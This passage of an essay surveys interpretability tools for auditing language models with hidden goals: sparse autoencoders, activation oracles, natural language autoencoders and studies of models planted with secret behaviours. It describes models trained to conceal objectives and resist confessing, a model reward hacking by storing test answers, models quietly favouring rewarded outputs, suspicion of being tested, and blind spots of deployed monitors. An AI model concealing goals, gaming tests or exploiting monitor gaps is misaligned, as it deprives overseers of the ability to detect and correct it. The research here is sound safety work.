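The main internal instrument was the sparse autoencoder, a network that learns a large set of directions, called features, and rewrites each activation as a sum of just a few of them. People or AI systems then label each feature by looking at the texts where it is strongest. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe later work in which Trenton Bricken and colleagues replaced the human teams with AI investigators. The investigators succeeded with a sparse autoencoder trained on data that included the invented documents,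 but failed with one trained without them. The autoencoder may therefore have served mainly to search for incriminating text.

### Fifty-six models with something to hide

One model is too few to show which instruments work in general. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore planted 14 behaviours in copies of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. The behaviours included flattering the user, favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and inventing citations about AI safety. They planted each behaviour in two ways, through example conversations or through documents describing it, and used two kinds of training to stop the models confessing. This gave 14 × 2 × 2 = 56 models.

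An AI investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, then examined each model 16 times with each set of tools. It could always hold ordinary conversations with the model. At the end of each examination it made ten guesses, and it succeeded if any of them described the planted behaviour. The table shows its success rate with some of the tools.

| Tool added to ordinary conversation | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
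| A helper that writes many fragments of plain text for the model to continue | 58.0% |
| A helper that has the model write the user's side of conversations | 53.2% |
| A helper that writes the first words of the model's answers | 51.6% |
| Summaries of earlier automated tests | 30.9% |
| The "honesty" direction | 22.3% |

The three best tools do not look inside the model. On the models that were easiest to audit, five internal tools raised the success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 percent on average. The same five lowered it by 3 to 4 points on the models whose training against confessing was more effective.

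Some tools produced good evidence that did not help the investigator. One model cheated on impossible coding problems by writing programs that stored the expected test answers. A sparse autoencoder picked out features for the format of programming contests, which was a strong hint, but the investigator kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. Another model grew steadily more enthusiastic as a conversation went on. Summaries described this directly, but the investigator mistook it for flattery. In other cases the investigator hardly used the tool. One tool let it have the model continue fragments of plain text, but when it had no helper to write the fragments, it never tried the tool in two thirds of the runs.

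Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap. They point out that checking a hypothesis against evidence is easy, but thinking of the right hypothesis is hard. A reading is of little use to an investigator who can't think what it might indicate, just as a Geiger counter's clicks are of little use to someone who hasn't been told about radiation. A more capable investigator might close much of the gap, since Claude Haiku 4.5 was a small model even when the researchers chose it.

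The results of automated audits can also depend heavily on what the auditor has read beforehand. In *Audit tools of the trade*, Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues (2026) gave AI auditors records of a model's earlier tests, and in one case the model's average score for cheating on coding tasks rose from 1.7 to 6.1 on a ten-point scale.

### Taking a planted objective out again

If an instrument has found the part of a network that produces a goal, removing that part should remove the behaviour. A study from July 2026, Wu and Che's *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models*, tested this. Their method compares a new model with several that researchers have already studied:

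1. Learn one shared set of 65,536 features from four reference models.
2. Reconstruct the new model's activations from these features as accurately as possible.
3. Subtract the reconstruction from the real activations. What remains is whatever the reference models' features do not account for.
4. Learn a second, smaller set of features from the remainder.

Wu and Che planted three objectives in each of two models: to promote a made-up dessert called Lunaria Mousse, to argue for Ptolemy's theory that planets move in epicycles, and to speak well of the Flying Spaghetti Monster. They ranked the features of the remainder by how much more active each feature was in answers that expressed the objective than in other answers. The top feature matched the planted objective in all six runs. On one of the two models they also tried a sparse autoencoder, whose best matching feature ranked 12th, and a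 method that compares models in pairs, whose best ranked 9th.

They then subtracted the six highest-ranked directions while the models wrote. The share of answers expressing the planted objective, averaged over all the objectives and both models, fell from 1.000 to 0.000. This result is unusually clear-cut for the field and is good evidence that the directions were involved in producing the behaviour.

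This is weaker evidence that the method would find an unknown goal. The researchers had planted the objectives themselves, so they knew which answers to compare. They also warn that the subtraction can make answers generic, and a model that gives generic answers to everything will not recommend a particular dessert either. The comparison also cannot reveal a goal that all the reference models share, because that goal would count as normal.

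The same study also examined an unmodified version of Qwen, a Chinese model, in which nobody had planted anything. The remainder included a group of features connected with emergency powers and public order. Suppressing them cut the share of political prompts Qwen refused from 100 to 64 percent. On another set of questions, the share of answers that stressed law and order fell from 100 to 42 percent. Responses to a hundred prompts about subjects such as recipes and mathematics were essentially unaffected. This is encouraging, but there is no independent record of why Qwen answers as it does, so the label on the features remains a hypothesis.

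### Asking one network about another

Labelling features takes a lot of work, and a goal may not correspond to any single one. An activation oracle avoids the labels. It is a language model trained to answer questions in English about another model's activations. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, use one as follows:

1. They give the suspect model a prompt and record its activations at one layer.
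2. They write a question for the oracle, such as "What is the secret word?", and put a row of placeholder symbols in front of it, one for each recorded activation.
3. As the oracle processes the placeholders, they add the recorded activations to its own. If the oracle's activation at a placeholder is h and the recorded one is v, the result is h + |h| × v/|v|, where |h| is the length of h. The rescaling gives both the same strength.
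4. The oracle answers the question in words.

The oracle starts as a copy of the model from which the suspect was made. It then learns from about a million examples with known answers. In some, it must identify the instructions a model had received. In others, it must judge whether a film review was positive, or predict the text just before or after the recorded activations. None of the examples come from models with secrets.

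Karvonen and colleagues tried their oracles on models trained to give hints about a secret word without ever saying it. One oracle named the word 21 percent of the time, compared with 4 percent for the best earlier method that examined the model's internals. On models that secretly followed coded instructions, the oracle scored 59 percent and the best earlier method 52 percent. The oracles had therefore learned something general about reading activations, but they were often wrong, and their answers didn't show which ones were wrong.

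An oracle that is right a fifth of the time would be useful if we could tell which answers were right. Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026), in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, tested four oracles that found the secret word in 17 to 65 percent of cases. The oracles' stated confidence was useless. In one pair of cases, both with the secret word "blue", an oracle gave 100 percent confidence to a right answer and to a wrong one. Asking each question twenty times and counting how often the answer recurred worked much better. In that pair, the right answer came up in 75 percent of the repetitions and the wrong one in 10 percent.

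The oracles did best when the researchers gave them a list of the 20 possible words and had them score each one. A quite different method from Amram (2026), in *Base Models Can Detect Hidden Intentions That Prompted Classifiers Miss*, also depends on a list. Amram told a model that it secretly wanted to harm the user but had no opportunity to do so, and should therefore act helpfully. He then removed every answer that looked at all suspicious. To detect the intention, he used the base model, which is the same model before its training as an assistant, and calculated for each answer x

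log P(x | the assistant secretly wants to harm the user) − log P(x | the assistant is an ordinary one)

This difference is positive if the answer is more probable under the first description. A single answer is weak evidence, so Amram added up the differences for 30 answers. Given one batch from the secretly hostile model and one from an ordinary model, the method gave the hostile batch the higher total 94 percent of the time. When he asked GPT-4.1 which description fitted the answers, it was right 48 percent of the time, no better than guessing. The model that had written the answers was right 36 percent of the time.

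In this case, a network contains information about intentions that its answers don't reveal. But Amram's method can only compare intentions that an investigator has already thought of and written down, such as "wants to harm the user" and "wants to be the user's friend".

An oracle can also fail to report information that is present in its own activations. In *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, Bersia and Gaintseva (2026) expected that an oracle trained on the activations of a model with a secret word would become a specialist in that model. In their clearest comparison, an oracle trained on the original model found the word 94 percent of the time, and oracles trained on models with other secrets found it 71 percent of the time. Oracles trained on a model with the same secret found it only 35 percent of the time, although a simple classifier could still recover the missing word from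 the oracle's own activations.

The oracle may have learned to ignore the word because it was present throughout training and never helped answer a question. Whatever the cause, the oracle failed to report something that had always been there. An oracle's failure to find anything hidden in a model is therefore poor evidence that nothing is hidden.

### From activations to English and back

A natural language autoencoder needs neither a question nor a list of possible answers. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues build it from two copies of the model they want to study:

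1. The first copy, the verbaliser, receives an activation in the place where a word would normally go and writes a description of it in a few short paragraphs.
2. The second copy, the reconstructor, sees only this description and tries to produce the original activation.
3. Training rewards the verbaliser for descriptions from which the reconstructor can recover the activation accurately, and trains the reconstructor to do so.

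If h is the original activation, ĥ the reconstruction and h̄ the average of all activations, the score is

1 − (average of |h − ĥ|²) / (average of |h − h̄|²)

A reconstructor that always produced the average activation, whatever the description, would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. If the squared distance is typically 10 between activations and their average, and 3 between reconstructions and the originals, the score is 1 − 3/10 = 0.7. The autoencoders in the study scored about 0.6 to 0.8.

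A description can score well without being true, or even readable. Two copies of the same model could in principle develop a private code. To discourage this, the researchers first trained both copies on another model's summaries of the preceding text, and then penalised the verbaliser for drifting too far from that style. They also checked for a code by paraphrasing the descriptions, reordering their points and translating them into French. The score fell only slightly, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

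The descriptions sometimes suggest explanations that nobody had thought of. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 occasionally answered English messages in another language. In one case it answered in Russian, and the descriptions referred to Russian long before the model wrote any. The message mentioned vodka, but the references to Russian began before that word, and the model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed it to "champagne". The model seemed locked into treating the user as not really an English speaker. The researchers guessed that some training examples paired a question translated into English with an answer left in its original language, and they later found such examples.

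The researchers also tested a description by editing it. Claude was completing a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", and the descriptions at the end of that line mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", made related changes elsewhere, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and used the difference between the two results as a steering direction. About half the time, the model ended the couplet with "mouse" or "house".

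In another experiment, the model's instructions showed that even numbers would earn a reward, and the user asked for an odd one. The model almost always gave an even number without mentioning the reward. After the researchers edited the descriptions to say that even numbers were penalised, and steered the model accordingly, it gave odd numbers much more often. Unlike "mouse", the edited word did not appear in the answer, so the steering had not simply made the model repeat it. But the behaviour was fragile, and the researchers could not reproduce it through the public version of the model.

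Fraser-Taliente and colleagues then gave the instrument to AI investigators to examine the model that Marks and colleagues had built. The investigators could find the hidden objective without any training data, which earlier tools had not reliably allowed. A typical investigator noticed chocolate in a recipe, then read in the descriptions that this was a known bias of reward models. However, the verbaliser began as a copy of the model under investigation, so it had also been trained on the invented documents. Its descriptions may have drawn partly on that training, and not only on the activation it was given. The choice of layer also mattered, since descriptions from an autoencoder trained on a later layer mentioned particular biases but not the idea that connected them.

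Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, used the instrument to find out how further training had changed a model. They subtracted the original model's activations from the retrained model's and had the verbaliser describe the difference. The descriptions revealed the secret word for most models that had one, even before the model had written anything. The method was less successful on models trained to give bad medical or financial advice, where the best existing methods for comparing models still did better.

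### Whether to believe the descriptions

Anthropic's public announcement, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), said that activations "encode Claude's thoughts" and presented the method as a way of turning those thoughts into text. The paper's claims are more cautious. It reports that the descriptions often contain false statements about the text the model has just read. When the text was about Korean historical records, for example, one description named a chronicle that the text never mentioned. The rate of false statements stayed roughly the same throughout training, while the reconstruction score rose.

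The descriptions are right more often about the general theme of a text than about names or quotations, and a statement is more likely to be true if it recurs in the descriptions of several neighbouring words. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore read the descriptions for recurring themes and confirm anything important by another method. But they measured accuracy only for statements about the text, which anyone can check. Nobody has a similar measure for statements about what the model wants or suspects.

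Šekrst and Geld argued in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (October 2026) that this gap follows from how the method works. The reconstructor needs only enough information to identify an activation, and a description can provide that even if part of it is false. Their example is a description with two parts: the activation responds to words such as "sorry" and "unfortunately", and it is the model deciding to soften bad news. The reconstructor may need only the first part. If so, deleting the second part, or replacing it with a claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class, would hardly change the score.

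Kripke drew this distinction between fixing what a word refers to and explaining what the thing is. Šekrst and Geld contrast the reconstruction score with a test by intervention. When researchers asked Claude for the capital of the state containing Dallas, they found a feature that seemed to stand for Texas. They replaced it with one for California, and the answer changed from Austin to Sacramento. If the researchers had been wrong about what the feature did, the replacement should not have produced Sacramento.

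Their argument is correct about the score, and it explains why false statements can survive training. The experiments with edited descriptions are better evidence, because the edits change the model's behaviour. Šekrst and Geld reply that these experiments show only that a state influences the choice. In the experiment with odd and even numbers, the state might be a belief about the reward, a record of the instructions or a tendency to produce even numbers, and steering could have the same effect in each case. Further experiments could distinguish these possibilities. A belief about the reward should also affect what the model does when it can earn the reward in some other way, whereas a tendency to produce even numbers should not.

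The same doubt applies to a more important use of the instrument, finding out whether a model suspects that it is being tested when it doesn't say so. In one safety test, Claude had the chance to blackmail an engineer and declined. It wrote nothing about a test, but the descriptions included the phrase "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me". In ten of 16 sets of test questions and scenarios, the descriptions indicated suspicion in more than 5 percent of conversations. In seven of those ten, the model never voiced any. The descriptions also indicated suspicion in 2 of 50 real coding sessions (4 percent), both of which were about designing tests.

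Making the test questions more realistic tended to reduce the signs of suspicion. Šekrst and Geld object that a state representing only the prompt's artificial style, and not the thought of being tested, would change in the same way. Their objection matters a great deal to someone who wants to know whether the model behaved well because it thought it was being watched, but hardly at all to a developer who only wants to know which tests are unrealistic.

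Anthropic's interpretability team took a middle position in December 2026. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Jack Lindsey wrote that fully explaining a model's mechanisms had proved difficult, but that translating its internal activity into text was proving tractable. The team therefore shifted its attention to safety work that could produce results within 18 months. Anthropic already bases monitors of deployed models on tools of this kind, but the team does not consider them reliable enough to be a main defence. That seems fair, given the evidence. A monitor that produces some false leads is still useful if people check what it flags, but the blind spots and invented details make it unsafe to declare a system safe because the monitor found nothing.

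### A test on goals that nobody planted

Almost all the successes so far involve things that researchers had planted in a model. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that such models may be unusually easy to audit, because narrow training changes only a small and recognisable part of a network. A goal that emerged gradually from ordinary training might be spread more widely. But planting a goal has the great advantage that researchers know the right answer, and any test on natural goals needs a substitute for that knowledge.

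Successful prediction could serve as the substitute. Two teams would study the same models, all produced by ordinary training. Both would observe the models' behaviour for the same length of time, but only one would have the internal instruments. An independent group would then choose new situations in which the plausible goals lead to different actions. Before these were run, each team would write down what goal it thought each model had and what the model would do in each situation. If the team with instruments predicted correctly far more often, over many models, it would be hard to deny that the instruments had revealed something about goals. If the two teams did equally well, the instruments would have added nothing to what the teams could learn from behaviour alone.

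The agents that attacked Hugging Face would have been good subjects for an experiment. An experimenter could have given one of them the chance to help another agent that had not asked, as evidence of whether it valued helping or only followed requests.

The independent group should also include models that give no cause for concern, because false alarms can outnumber correct ones when dangerous goals are rare. Suppose one model in a hundred has a dangerous hidden goal, and an instrument flags 90 percent of these models but also 10 percent of the others. Among 1,000 models, it would flag 9 of the 10 dangerous ones and 99 harmless ones, so only about 8 percent of the flagged models would be dangerous.

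Training records could provide a second check. If the instruments suggested that a certain kind of training example had produced a goal, developers could look for such examples, remove them and retrain the model. The goal should then weaken or disappear, and removing a similar number of unrelated examples should not affect it. The answers in Russian passed the first half of this check, since the faulty examples did exist, but that case involved a habit rather than a goal.

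Neither check requires a word for the goal. A team might find a direction it could not describe, as Schut and colleagues did in AlphaZero, and still use it to predict which of two actions a model would take. It could also change that choice by subtracting the direction. The team would then know something about the model's goal that it could not yet put into words. But it could not say whether the goal was good until it had seen enough of its effects.
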